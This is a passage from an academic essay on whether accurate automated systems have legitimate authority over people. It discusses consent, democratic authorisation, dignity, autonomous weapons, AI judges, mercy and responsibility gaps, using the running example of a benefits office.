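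Peter then defends expertise as one possible ground of authority. She borrows the philosopher David Enoch's distinction between pointing out a reason someone already has and triggering a reason. Telling a woman that it is her grandmother's birthday points out a reason she already had to telephone. A pedestrian who steps into the road triggers a reason, because drivers had a standing reason to stop if anyone crossed. A directive to drive on the left also triggers a reason, since drivers already had reason to coordinate and the directive settles how. The retirement expert only gives advice, because she triggers no such reason.

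The same distinction separates the office from a stranger who correctly works out that the claimant is over the limit. The claimant plausibly has a standing reason to return public money if the body that runs the fund properly asks for it. Only the office's letter triggers that reason, even if the stranger's letter states the same sum. This explains how an accurate decision can bind her, but only because the office is already the body that runs the fund.

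Political expertise also soon reaches its limits. Peter mentions abortion, climate change and social services as subjects on which people validly contest what the experts say. Governments still have to decide, so they need a basis for authority other than expertise, which she finds in Darwall's idea of mutual accountability. Two people who cannot agree on who is right can still appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the arbitrator's decision.

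She thinks that disregarding available expertise makes an authority less legitimate, so the benefits office would weaken its claim to authority if it kept checking incomes by hand, with five times as many errors. But if it let the software choose between the annual and monthly standards, it would be relying on expertise that nobody has. The better the software is at a question with a checkable answer, the stronger the case for deferring to it on that question, but its record there does not justify deferring to it on other questions.

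### Who, how and for what

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) asks who exercises power over people, how, and for what ends, and these questions help clarify the role of accuracy. Power over people here means the ability to substantially affect their interests, options or beliefs. It needs justifying even when its holder uses it well, because it can limit people's freedom, set some people above others and take shared decisions out of their hands.

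Accuracy is only partly relevant to whether power serves good ends. The forecast of healthcare costs described earlier could have been perfect and still have served a bad goal. Accuracy matters more to how power is used, since Lazar wants power-holders to get matters right and to treat like cases alike. But he also wants people to be able to understand decisions, contest them and remove those who persistently misuse their position, and a system could get every claim right without allowing any of this. Accuracy also does not establish who should hold the power.

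Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could warn people who had been near someone infected, but they worked properly only with a protocol that Google and Apple controlled. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not send information to human contact tracers. In doing so, they decided for whole populations how to weigh privacy against public health. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he thinks the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries either way.

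Better procedures do not give a decision-maker the right to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasoning. The board may improve how Meta moderates speech, but it cannot justify Meta's power to do so. The need for a justification is more pressing when such power operates at a large scale. Lazar observes that a single person once had to go through legislatures and courts to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions, but the head of Northpointe, which made the COMPAS risk tool, could do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

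Sometimes a power should be used even by someone who isn't entitled to it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, an illegitimate regime that was still right to enforce its law against murder. If the unauthorised firm's system prevents 800 errors a year, it might be better to leave it running while parliament decides who should be in charge. The firm's lack of authority would still be a wrong that somebody had to correct.

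### Danaher on government by algorithm

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), adapted the argument about experts to machines. An algocracy, in his sense, is a system of government in which algorithms structure how people deal with information and with one another. It need not involve machines seizing power, and officials may still be present. He set aside the secret collection of data, which others had discussed at length, and concentrated on opacity, the worry that people cannot follow the reasoning behind decisions. His argument is short:

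1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Older warehouses kept books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's software put each item wherever there was room, so unrelated products sat side by side. The method was efficient and its purpose was easy to understand, but workers couldn't find anything unless the software plotted a route to it. Danaher feared that public administration would become similarly dependent on software as it adopted one useful system after another.

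Danaher argues that a state that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine the factors a system uses, though not every detail of its workings. Knowing roughly what the system does, for instance that it picks out likely tax evaders, is not enough. Trade secrets, machine learning and programs built on top of other programs all make these factors hard to examine. Danaher also considers whether the real threat is the small group of people who write the software. If it is, he argues, they are experts ruling without acceptable authority, which is the same problem Estlund raises.

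Danaher himself provides much of the material for a reply. He judges legitimacy by outcomes as well as procedures, because procedure alone could justify a respectful process that reliably ended badly. He accepts that algorithms could help understaffed agencies find tax evaders. He also reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky adds that some public unease may come from a majority who would rather keep officials biased in their favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build bias into software, but he concludes that people should weigh the loss of understanding against better and fairer results. An opaque system could then be the more legitimate option overall.

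Whether the second premise holds also depends on the system. A program that compares an income with a limit can be easier to follow than the official it replaces, and Danaher concedes that human experts may be unable to explain everything they know. His argument is strongest against large learned models. Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) makes the same complaint about the most powerful AI systems, which he considers so hard to understand that he doubts they could meet even a basic requirement of publicity.

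The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives a different reply. He holds that AI creates no new need for justification where a system was already coercive or where AI doesn't make coercion more pervasive. That seems right for software that only does the office's arithmetic. His view fails once the firm chooses how to average a fruit picker's earnings, because the firm is then a new party with power over her, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue against him that such a party needs its own justification.

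### Consent

If accuracy does not give anyone the right to decide, that right must come from something else. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources: consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. Consent is the most familiar, because it turns an interference into something a person has chosen. It works only if the person knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative.

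People often cannot consent to automated decisions because firms and agencies do not tell them that a system is being used. Disclosure would solve that problem, but Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it would be enough, because some people will never understand how the system works, and informed consent arguably also requires knowing about its training data and likely effects. This standard may be too demanding. Patients validly consent to blood tests without knowing any chemistry, provided they know what the test is for, how often it is wrong and what will follow from the result. An office could give claimants the same information about an automated system.

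The lack of alternatives is harder to repair. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use a risk tool, and a claimant cannot take her claim to a rival state. Even where alternatives exist, they may be useless, like a school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away to reach. Stone and Mittelstadt note that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so a rule based on consent would leave them the most exposed to illegitimate systems. They conclude that consent can justify low-stakes uses, where people can realistically go without. Agreeing to automated processing on a benefits form would not justify it if the claimant's only other choice was to go hungry. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, warns more generally that AI systems can appear to give people a choice while weakening their ability to choose.

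Tacit consent would not require people to tick a box. John Locke held that people consent to a state's authority by enjoying its benefits, and an office could similarly claim that anyone who applies to it consents to its authority. Estlund objects that a person could then consent without realising it. The point of requiring consent is to let people control whether they come under an authority, and they cannot control what they do unknowingly.

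Authority might also rest on what people would agree to. Rubel, Castro and Pham explain in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* that hardly anyone has actually agreed to be governed, so some theorists ask whether reasonable people could. John Christman's test is whether citizens would feel understandably alienated from a principle after reflecting on it in the light of their own values. Reasonable people would more readily accept a system that makes fewer mistakes, but they could probably also accept the old officials or several rival systems. Hypothetical consent can rule out arrangements that no reasonable person would accept, but it can't show that anyone gave a particular office permission to use a particular system.

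Estlund raises the possibility that some refusals to consent are void, just as consent is void when a man hands over his car at gunpoint. A person whose refusal was void would be bound as if she had agreed. A passenger who refuses to follow a competent flight attendant out of a burning plane might be an example. It is much less clear whether the claimant's refusal to let a machine decide is void. If she alone opts out, the office has to decide one claim by hand, which does little harm, but if every claimant opts out, the office goes back to making 1,000 errors a year.

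Consent has the most force in medicine. Estlund says that a doctor's right to make decisions about patients and perform procedures on them comes mainly from the patients' consent, not from the doctor's expertise. If that is right, the same should hold when the expert is a machine, even one that is better than the doctor. However, a patient who says she has a right to refuse AI diagnosis may mean one of several things.

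She may mean that the hospital must not run her scan through the software without her agreement. This is a strong claim, close to the right to refuse a blood test, and it holds even if the software is good and her reason for refusing is foolish. She may instead mean that the hospital must find a radiologist to read the scan. That is a claim on other people's time, and the argument for the better decision gives the hospital some reason to refuse it, because the radiologist might be slower and less accurate and other patients are waiting. Her right to refuse the software does not by itself give her a right to a radiologist, just as refusing one drug does not oblige the hospital to supply a worse one.

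A diagnosis leaves a patient more choice than a benefit refusal does. She can still decline treatment, so an accurate diagnostic system can advise her without ruling her. She has less choice if an insurer will pay only for treatment that the system recommends, or if her illness endangers others. Raz remarks that locking up people with a dangerous disease can be justified as protecting the public, without being an exercise of authority over them. To confine her on that ground, the hospital would need neither her consent nor a claim that the machine had authority.

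### Public reason

The second candidate is public reason, the basis of John Rawls's account of legitimacy. Rawls holds that political power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. The reasons for using that power must come from common sense, uncontroversial science and shared political values, not from one group's religion or philosophy.

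Stone and Mittelstadt think appealing to shared reasons works for the basic structure of society but poorly for the details of a decision system. Their example is predicting who will reoffend. Somebody has to decide how many people who would not reoffend the state may detain in order to stop one who would. Reasonable citizens will disagree about the number because they disagree about how much harm prison does to a person's work, health and family, and the reasons they share are not enough to settle the question.

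They allow two exceptions. The first is for systems central enough to be part of society's basic structure, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued some now are. The second is for single professions, whose members may share enough beliefs to settle more questions. A national benefits system might well fall under the first exception. Even then, public reasons would probably establish only general requirements, such as that claimants be treated as equals and have some way to object. They would not settle whether to average income over a year or count it by the month.

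### Democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously hopeful about democratic authorisation, which can settle questions on which reasonable people continue to disagree. They argue that unauthorised power is wrong because it is unequal, since some people decide for others who have no comparable say. Democracy addresses this inequality by giving citizens equal influence over the rules, but it does not guarantee good results.

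Voters can have equal influence through elected representatives, without a referendum on every system. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, want representatives to be beholden to voters, who should choose them in free elections, know what policies they propose and be able to contest what they do. Neither voters nor their representatives need to settle technical matters. Parliaments authorise insurance companies by setting rules on capital, accreditation and discrimination, and leave insurers to calculate each premium. They could authorise decision systems in the same way.

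The weak point of this argument is that citizens never have equal influence. Money and education give some people far more than others, and benefit claimants are unlikely to be among those with more. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democracy can still confer some. Philip Pettit offers a way to judge how much. As Rubel and colleagues describe it, citizens should be able to regard a decision that goes against them as just tough luck. A claimant might see it that way if her party lost the vote on the income limit. She would find that harder if the decision came from an averaging rule that nobody had voted on because it was in the firm's code.

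### Could a legislature let the machine decide alone?

Suppose a parliament passes a law under which the system decides every claim and no official takes part. Whether this gives the system the right to decide depends on what else the law contains.

In one version, parliament sets the income limit, chooses the annual standard, makes a department responsible and keeps the power to change or end the scheme. Claimants can challenge a decision before a body that voters' representatives control. The system only finds the facts and applies the rule. This arrangement seems to have all the authority it needs. It would give Peter expertise where it exists and accountability elsewhere. Lazar holds that people keep the power when software applies rules they programmed and stays under their control, and here those people have been authorised. The law also fits the insurance example, and it leaves the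 machine less discretion than an insurer has.

If software cannot issue a binding decision, that affects whose decision it is more than whether the arrangement is allowed. The department would be issuing the refusal by means of software, much as a council issues a parking fine using a ticket printer. Some accounts of authority do suggest that software cannot issue binding decisions. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes that legal philosophers since Raz commonly understand authority as involving a claim to be legitimate, which a program does not obviously make. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, holds that only personal and rationally competent beings can authoritatively tell others what to do.

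In a second version, the law says only that people "in genuine need" must receive support, and the system learns from past cases what counts as need. Legislatures often leave vague phrases like this for officials to interpret, so vagueness alone does not make the law invalid. But voters may be unable to find out what standard the system has learned, so they can hardly instruct their representatives to change it. If the department could state the standard in ordinary language and parliament adopted it, this law would be much like the first. Parliament would otherwise have authorised a policy without knowing what it was. Close agreement with past decisions would not solve this problem, because parliament needs to authorise the standard itself.

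A third law gives the system power over benefits with no way to take it back. If the system would run them better than any future parliament, it could pass Raz's main test. But today's voters would be using their equal influence to deny future voters any influence. Lazar thinks it extremely unlikely that a system beyond its makers' effective control could have proper authority, even if it were reliably aligned with human interests. He also questions whether a people who handed over important parts of their government in this way would still be a society of equals. An elected parliament can appoint such a system, but its vote does not give the system continuing democratic authority over people who can no longer remove it.

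The first law is valid on most of these accounts, and it lets the system decide a claim without an official. The government can therefore have the authority to refuse a claimant by machine. If she still objects that no person considered her case, her complaint must be about how the state treated her, because the people who made the rules were entitled to make them.

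## Dignity, reasons and being judged by an equal

A claimant who objects that no person considered her case may feel that being processed by a machine was degrading, think that a machine cannot give the kind of reasons the state owes, or object that whatever judged her could never be in her position. Perfect accuracy would not answer these complaints, because none of them depends on an error. But they don't all apply to the same decisions, and for some it would be enough for a person to review or explain the decision rather than make it.

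### Being treated as data

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, studied the role of dignity in data protection law on automated decisions. She describes the underlying idea as the view that "to treat a human in a wholly computational manner reduces the individual's dignity". The claimant could say that the office turned the facts of her life into a number and compared it with another number.

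The law makes her income the only fact that matters, so an official deciding her claim would also have looked up one figure and checked it against the limit. If that is degrading, the rule is at fault. The complaint is stronger when a person would have considered more than the machine does, as when a judge listens to a defendant describe his childhood before sentencing him.

Huq replies that an impersonal machine can spare people humiliation. To claim benefits, a woman may have to tell a stranger across a counter that her husband has left and that she cannot afford food. The stranger may sneer at her, which an online form can't do. So a human decision is not always the more dignified one. Some people would still feel worse with nobody to talk to. An office could respect both preferences by offering the form and the counter, with the machine deciding in either case.

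The argument would cover too much if every computation about a person were degrading. Councils use cameras to issue parking fines automatically, and few drivers feel degraded by it. A parking fine expresses almost no opinion of the driver, whereas a prison sentence publicly condemns someone for what he did. A refused loan falls in between, because it can suggest that the bank thinks the applicant unreliable. The argument is therefore strongest for prison sentences, but even there it mainly supports having a person listen to the defendant. Listening would be a sham if nothing the defendant said could change the result, so the listener would need at least a reviewer's power to alter the sentence.

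Tamez and Symons (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the dignity of the judiciary* that judges also have dignity at stake, because of their role in society. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein acknowledge that officials who lose their discretion may feel like parts of a machine, but answer that "The goal of judgment is accuracy, not individual expression" (quoted by the legal philosopher John Tasioulas in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*). That seems right as far as the claimant is concerned. An official's wish for satisfying work may be a good reason to redesign the job, but it doesn't entitle him to decide the claimant's case less well than a machine would.

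### Weapons that choose their targets

A narrower claim about dignity concerns killing. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns (2017) discusses weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone has activated them. He called for a moratorium on them in 2013, when he was the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He separates the question "can they do it?", which is about whether the weapons hit only people whom the law of war allows soldiers to kill, from the question "should they do it?", which still has to be answered even if they do.

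Suppose an autonomous weapon correctly identifies an enemy soldier as a lawful target and kills him. Heyns thinks this still wrongs the soldier, partly because nobody decided that he in particular should die. The programmers and the officer who activated the weapon made their decisions in advance, about people they could only imagine. Heyns compares this with a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides beforehand that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die. Human rights lawyers widely regard such laws as a violation of the right to life, and their objection doesn't depend on a prisoner being innocent.

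He also argues that the weapon treats the soldier as an object to destroy and leaves him nobody to appeal to. At present, a lawful attack goes ahead only if a person also thinks it is warranted, and Heyns fears that autonomous weapons would remove this second barrier. In December 1943, a German pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Engineers could program a weapon to spare crippled aircraft, which would save some of the same lives. But the crew would then survive because of a rule, without anyone having seen them and decided not to shoot.

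The main reply is that accurate weapons would save lives. Heyns calls soldiers' compliance with the law of war "appallingly low" and accepts that machines might avoid atrocities that people commit out of fear or revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended some autonomous weapons on this ground. If soldiers would kill 20 civilians by mistake in an attack and an autonomous weapon would kill five, 15 more civilians would die if the commander rejected the weapon out of respect for the enemy's dignity, and the enemy soldiers would still die.

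Heyns answers that the right to life protects a dignified life, not mere survival. He points to a 2006 decision in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, even to save people on the ground. The case gives his argument limited support, because the court was protecting innocent passengers from being deliberately killed by the state, whereas the commander would be choosing between two ways of attacking the same lawful targets. The 15 civilians have dignity too, and it is hard to see why the manner of a soldier's death should matter more than whether the civilians live.

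Heyns wants human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack but doesn't ask for it before every shot, which makes this conflict less common. He said in 2013 that "the taking of any human life deserves as a minimum some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. A commander could study a particular attack, conclude that it was necessary and then let an accurate weapon carry it out. The choice between dignity and lives would remain when there was no time for this or no working radio link.

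Heyns's argument requires a person to decide on the attack and approve it before it happens. An officer with only a chance to cancel it would not be enough. The argument covers deliberate killing, and so would cover a death sentence. Heyns distinguishes weapons from driverless cars because carmakers design their cars to avoid hitting anyone, even though the cars may have to choose whom to hit. He extends the point to courts, and expects people to reject computer judges even if lawyers couldn't tell their rulings from human ones. For prison sentences he relies more on this intuition than on the argument about killing, which clearly does not cover a loan or a parking fine.

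### Explanations for the public

The refusal letter states the claimant's income, the limit and the law, and she may consider that a full explanation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the office owes an explanation mainly to the political community in whose name it acts, rather than to her. Under what he calls a publicity requirement, any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are using their power properly and whether they have a right to it.

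Lazar bases the requirement on the idea that citizens authorise the people who govern them. Authorising resembles consenting, and people can hardly consent to what they know nothing about. They also can't withdraw permission if they can't tell whether it is still in force. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer system that keeps no record of its choices. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up some litter. The stranger may be a constable, but neither of them can prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives the resident any reason to obey.

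Lazar has a further argument that applies even when every decision is good. Imagine a man who follows his horoscope in everything and, by luck, makes all the right choices. A second man makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the second man governs his own life more fully. Similarly, a community governs itself less when its officials rely on a system that nobody understands, however well things turn out.

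But a tested system, unlike the first man, does not depend on luck. A sailor who navigates by compass without understanding magnetism still seems to be in charge of her voyage, because she has good reason to trust the compass. Lazar considers a version of this objection from medicine, where most people would choose a more effective treatment that doctors can't explain over a less effective one that they can. He replies that patients don't need to understand the treatment because trials have tested it and because they can trust doctors whose interests match their own. A benefits office can test its system against claimants' true incomes, but it may also be under pressure to save money, which gives the public a reason to ask for more than good test results.

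The explanation can usually be about the system as a whole. Citizens need to know what rule the software applies, what data it uses and who approved it. They should also be able to learn whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, since a decision can be right by accident. Lazar's example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system demanded repayments from people on benefits. Explaining its decisions revealed that it averaged people's incomes in a way that officials had no right to use. An explanation of the invented office's software would likewise show voters that someone had chosen the annual standard over the monthly one.

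Lazar's argument requires the least human involvement of those in this section. He would let a machine decide every case if people can explain how it does so and, when the stakes are high enough, explain a particular decision. This requirement covers both criminal sentences and parking fines because courts and councils act in the public's name, though a general explanation of the system would be enough for a fine. A bank lends its own money and merely has the public's permission to do so. Lazar thinks it must be able to show that it has this permission, but it may not have to give reasons for each loan decision. He would demand more of companies that do a government's work for it, such as online platforms that enforce copyright.

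### A judge who stands behind the ruling

Tasioulas asks for more than this from courts. He considers a proposal to replace appeal judges with machines and tests it against the rule of law, the value that machines seem best placed to serve. He uses a deliberately modest version of that ideal, from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. For example, laws must be public, clear and reasonably stable, and officials must decide cases according to the laws they have announced. Human judges often fail to meet these standards. In one American study, courts assigned asylum applications to judges at random, and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%.

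The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks only the result matters, so he would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas disagrees because he thinks the rule of law is meant to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them. Law does this when it lets people plan their lives around rules that officials will also follow. Officials must therefore base their decisions on the rules, rather than make decisions that happen to match them.

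A machine can give right answers for the wrong reasons. Researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies and found that it relied on snow in the background. A court's system might likewise reach the correct ruling from some pattern in old cases, and then it or a second program might write a legal justification. Tasioulas calls such a justification "a fool's gold version" of a reason, because it had no effect on the decision.

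The benefits office's software easily passes this test if it only compares an income with a limit. It refused the claimant because her income was over the limit. So the need for an explanation is not by itself a reason to replace such a program with a person. The worry is more serious for large learned systems, including language models that write fluent legal reasons, because the reason they give may not be the one that produced the answer.

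Tasioulas's second objection also applies to the simple program. A judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it and to a particular ruling as what the law requires, so she can answer for that ruling to the person who lost. In his view, no existing machine can make such a commitment, because none can step back and consider whether the law deserves its loyalty. The people who designed and installed the machine do answer for it, but to everyone it affects and for its performance in general. Tasioulas thinks this is quite different from deciding one person's case and standing behind the decision.

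Volokh values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only for the good rulings they produce. Tasioulas points to people who want their day in court even though they expect to lose. He also mentions the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew the judge might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Her report is evidence that people want a judge who answers to them, which is compatible with Volokh's view that they are wrong to want this if it leads to worse decisions.

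Another objection is that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges are busy and their reasons may be rationalisations. He replies that human judges at least could live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. That is a rather small benefit for someone who has waited two years for a hearing and then gets ten minutes with a distracted judge. Tasioulas doesn't claim that this benefit always outweighs speed and consistency. He thinks people should weigh them against each other for each proposed use.

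His argument requires a human decider. A judge could stand behind a ruling proposed by a machine if she had studied the case and agreed, but not if she had signed a hundred such proposals in a morning. The argument fits criminal sentences and contested appeals best. It matters little whether an official personally answers for a parking fine, and a motorist who cares about that can appeal. The argument mostly doesn't apply to loans, because a bank is applying its own policy rather than the law.

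### The same words without the reasons

A more radical view is that a machine's ruling is defective as a legal decision even if it matches a good judge's ruling word for word. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues for this with a thought experiment in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. In a universe where physics determines everything, a Martian knows the position of every particle and can predict exactly what any judge will write. In another universe, patterns in existing texts determine all later texts, and a "syntax monster" predicts rulings from those patterns. People in each universe appoint the creature as their judge.

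The court rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only reply that, given how the particles were arranged, the court's printer would have produced this ruling if a person had been judging. The monster can only cite regularities in the arrangement of letters. The printed opinion may well mention a broken promise, since a human judge would have mentioned one, but neither creature decided the case because of it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi notes that social scientists also explain rulings by their causes, such as a judge's missed lunch. If a judge gave her missed lunch as her whole answer, Tom could reasonably dismiss it.

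Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any legal system worth having expects judges to reach the right outcome on the right grounds. He holds that AI systems cannot meet this expectation, however much they improve, because they work by correlation.

The thought experiment shows that identical words can have different grounds. It doesn't show that real systems resemble the monster, because the monster, by stipulation, can only predict text. A program that checks an income against a limit isn't predicting what an official would write. Language models are a harder case. If a model works through a legal argument and changes its answer when someone corrects a step, it is at least disputable whether it merely follows correlations between words. People who think the argument actually helps produce the answer will not accept that the model lacks grounds.

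Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument concerns legal rulings, so it applies to a criminal sentence but not to a loan decision. It also requires a person to decide, although a judge could apparently supply the missing grounds without writing anything. If she read the monster's draft, found its reasons convincing and issued it for those reasons, Tom would receive the same document, but it would be a valid ruling. A council's automatic parking fine might also lack proper grounds, but a magistrate who heard the motorist's appeal could provide them.

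### Judges who leave out their real reasons

These arguments assume that a good judge can say truthfully why she decided as she did. Cox doubts this, and her argument concerns judges who know their own reasons and have good ones, yet are uncertain what they ought to do. It doesn't rely on the usual criticisms of human judges, which are that the mind is opaque or that judges hide their prejudices.

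Suppose an official pays the fruit picker's winter claim as a precaution, although she thinks that the annual standard, which rules it out, is probably right. In her decision letter, she could cite the monthly standard, which she thinks is probably wrong, or the annual standard, which would justify refusing the claim. Neither letter would give her actual reason, which was a comparison of risks.

Cox thinks that judges who respond rationally to uncertainty are often in this position, so their opinions are incomplete or don't match how they reached their decisions. Critics who reject machines for giving unfaithful explanations would have to reject these judges too. She concludes that the demand for a faithful explanation gives no reason to prefer even a conscientious judge to a machine.

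The official could, however, write a third letter saying that she was unsure which standard was right and paid the claim because of what was at stake. Judges may be reluctant to write this way, but they can, and Lazar's argument gives the public a reason to want it. If officials regularly pay doubtful claims out of caution, they are following a policy that voters should know about.

Her argument weakens Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view less than it weakens the demand for faithful explanations. The official who paid the fruit picker had a reason that could justify the payment, even if she kept it out of the letter, while the syntax monster had no such reason. The argument does weaken part of Tasioulas's case, because he wants the stated justification to be the one that produced the ruling. But a judge can be unsure and still take responsibility for what she decided. If the law specifies the standard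 clearly, Cox's problem doesn't arise for the woman who was over the limit, because the official can give her complete and true reasons in one sentence.

### Judges who could be defendants

The third complaint was that whatever judged the claimant could never be in her position. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) developed this complaint into a defence of human judgment that they wanted to hold even as machines improved. They argued for role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, so that the people on either side of a decision could in principle have changed places.

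Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors who convict a neighbour of theft live under the same law of theft, and another jury could one day try them. Each can look at the defendant and think, "there but for the grace of God go I". Because citizens are judging one another under rules they share, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see the verdict as a form of self-government. They don't claim that this is why juries began, only that it is among the best reasons to keep them. A machine can't go to prison, so it can't judge on these terms, and they think the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

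A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, links the argument to dignity. The reviewer objects that a robot judge cannot experience punishment as a person does. This objection would hold even if the robot and the defendant could change places. If a law let courts switch off a faulty robot judge, the robot would be subject to judgment, but it still wouldn't know what ten years in a cell is like.

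Human courts don't always meet the reversibility condition either. A judge who orders a deportation is usually a citizen, whom no court could deport. An adult judge in a youth court is too old to be tried there. Either these courts are undemocratic, which few people believe, or a looser kind of reversibility is enough, such as living under the same legal system as the defendant. The looser the condition, the more easily an automated office might satisfy it. The director, the engineers and the legislators who set the income limit could all lose their jobs and have to claim benefits from the same system.

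Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who also thinks AI rulings lack grounds, is unconvinced by this argument. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), he accepts that role-reversibility is necessary for democratic government as long as people are the judges. But he sees it as a formal condition that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end could be restraint. A king who is above the law may punish theft savagely because he will never stand trial for it, and making him subject to the law gives him a reason to be moderate. A machine has no privileges to protect, so its rulings might be moderate even if it is never at risk of punishment.

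This reply succeeds if reversibility matters only for its effects. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat it as a matter of principle that would justify keeping some judgments human even if machines did better by every measure of welfare. On their view, a defendant loses something when a fairer machine replaces a jury of his equals. Someone who disagrees will ask what he has lost, since the machine makes a wrongful conviction less likely.

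The argument requires human decision-makers, and it is strongest for criminal verdicts and sentences. Parking fines easily meet the looser version of the condition, because the people who make and enforce parking rules also park cars. The argument applies less to loans, because a bank doesn't act for the whole community when it turns someone down.

### Mercy

One way to answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi is to name an end that machines could not serve. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), published the same day as his reply, proposes mercy as such an end. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that a judge who could herself have been the defendant finds it easier to be merciful. They hold that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

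Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguished justice, which gives people what they deserve, from mercy, which is undeserved by definition and which legal rules cannot fully explain. The law school concludes in its summary that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, but not that automating it is impossible.

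The point about rules supports only the weaker claim, because a learned system doesn't need a rule that anyone can state. If engineers trained one on thousands of sentences handed down by lenient judges, it might shorten sentences in much the same cases, and perhaps nobody could say exactly which cases those were. To show that this would not be mercy, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need a claim about what mercy is. They could say that only someone who understands what a punishment means, and chooses not to impose it, can show mercy. That is plausible, and it would make automated mercy impossible by definition, but the prisoner would still go home two years early under either system.

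Some legal theorists oppose any mercy in the courts. *Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who called it "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who thought it unfair to both victim and offender. The article also lists Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff among mercy's defenders. If the critics are right, a machine that never showed mercy would be an improvement. Tasioulas, who has defended mercy elsewhere, suggests a middle course in which the law itself is merciful. Sentencing guidelines may tell judges to be lenient with offenders who repent, and software could follow such a guideline once someone had established that the repentance was real.

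Mercy is also hard to reconcile with the demand for reasons. Suppose two burglars have the same record and a judge spares one of them. If she can explain why, another judge could apply her explanation to the next burglar, and it begins to look like a rule. If she can't, the other burglar has a fair complaint, and the public can't tell mercy from favouritism. Tasioulas thinks merciful judges respond to real reasons, which would ease the difficulty. But the more fully judges can state those reasons, the less they do that an automated system couldn't.

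Mercy is relevant wherever someone has the power to impose a burden and is allowed to waive it. Examples include a prison sentence and a parking fine for a man who left his car outside a hospital while his wife was in labour. A bank can also forgive a loan, though it is then being generous with its own money. An official probably has no right to pay a claimant benefits that the law denies her, but he might have the power to let her keep an advance she has already received.

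The person who shows mercy doesn't have to make the original decision in any of these cases. A machine could set every sentence, and a judge or pardons board could have the power to reduce it but never to increase it. The reviewer's role would be to show mercy to people whose sentences were right, not to correct the machine.

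## Who is responsible when the output is right

If a machine sets a prison sentence and a judge can only shorten it, the judge is responsible for whether she shortens it, but it is less clear who is responsible for the sentence itself. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about machines that cause harm. They usually call the problem a "responsibility gap", a term from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It arises when a machine produces an outcome for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

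Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for what it does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it has a flaw. A machine that keeps learning after someone switches it on fits neither case. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer gave it a sound method of learning, but it acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that neither of them had enough control to be responsible. He also thinks it doesn't help to know that 97% of such machines work well, because this one could still make a mistake.

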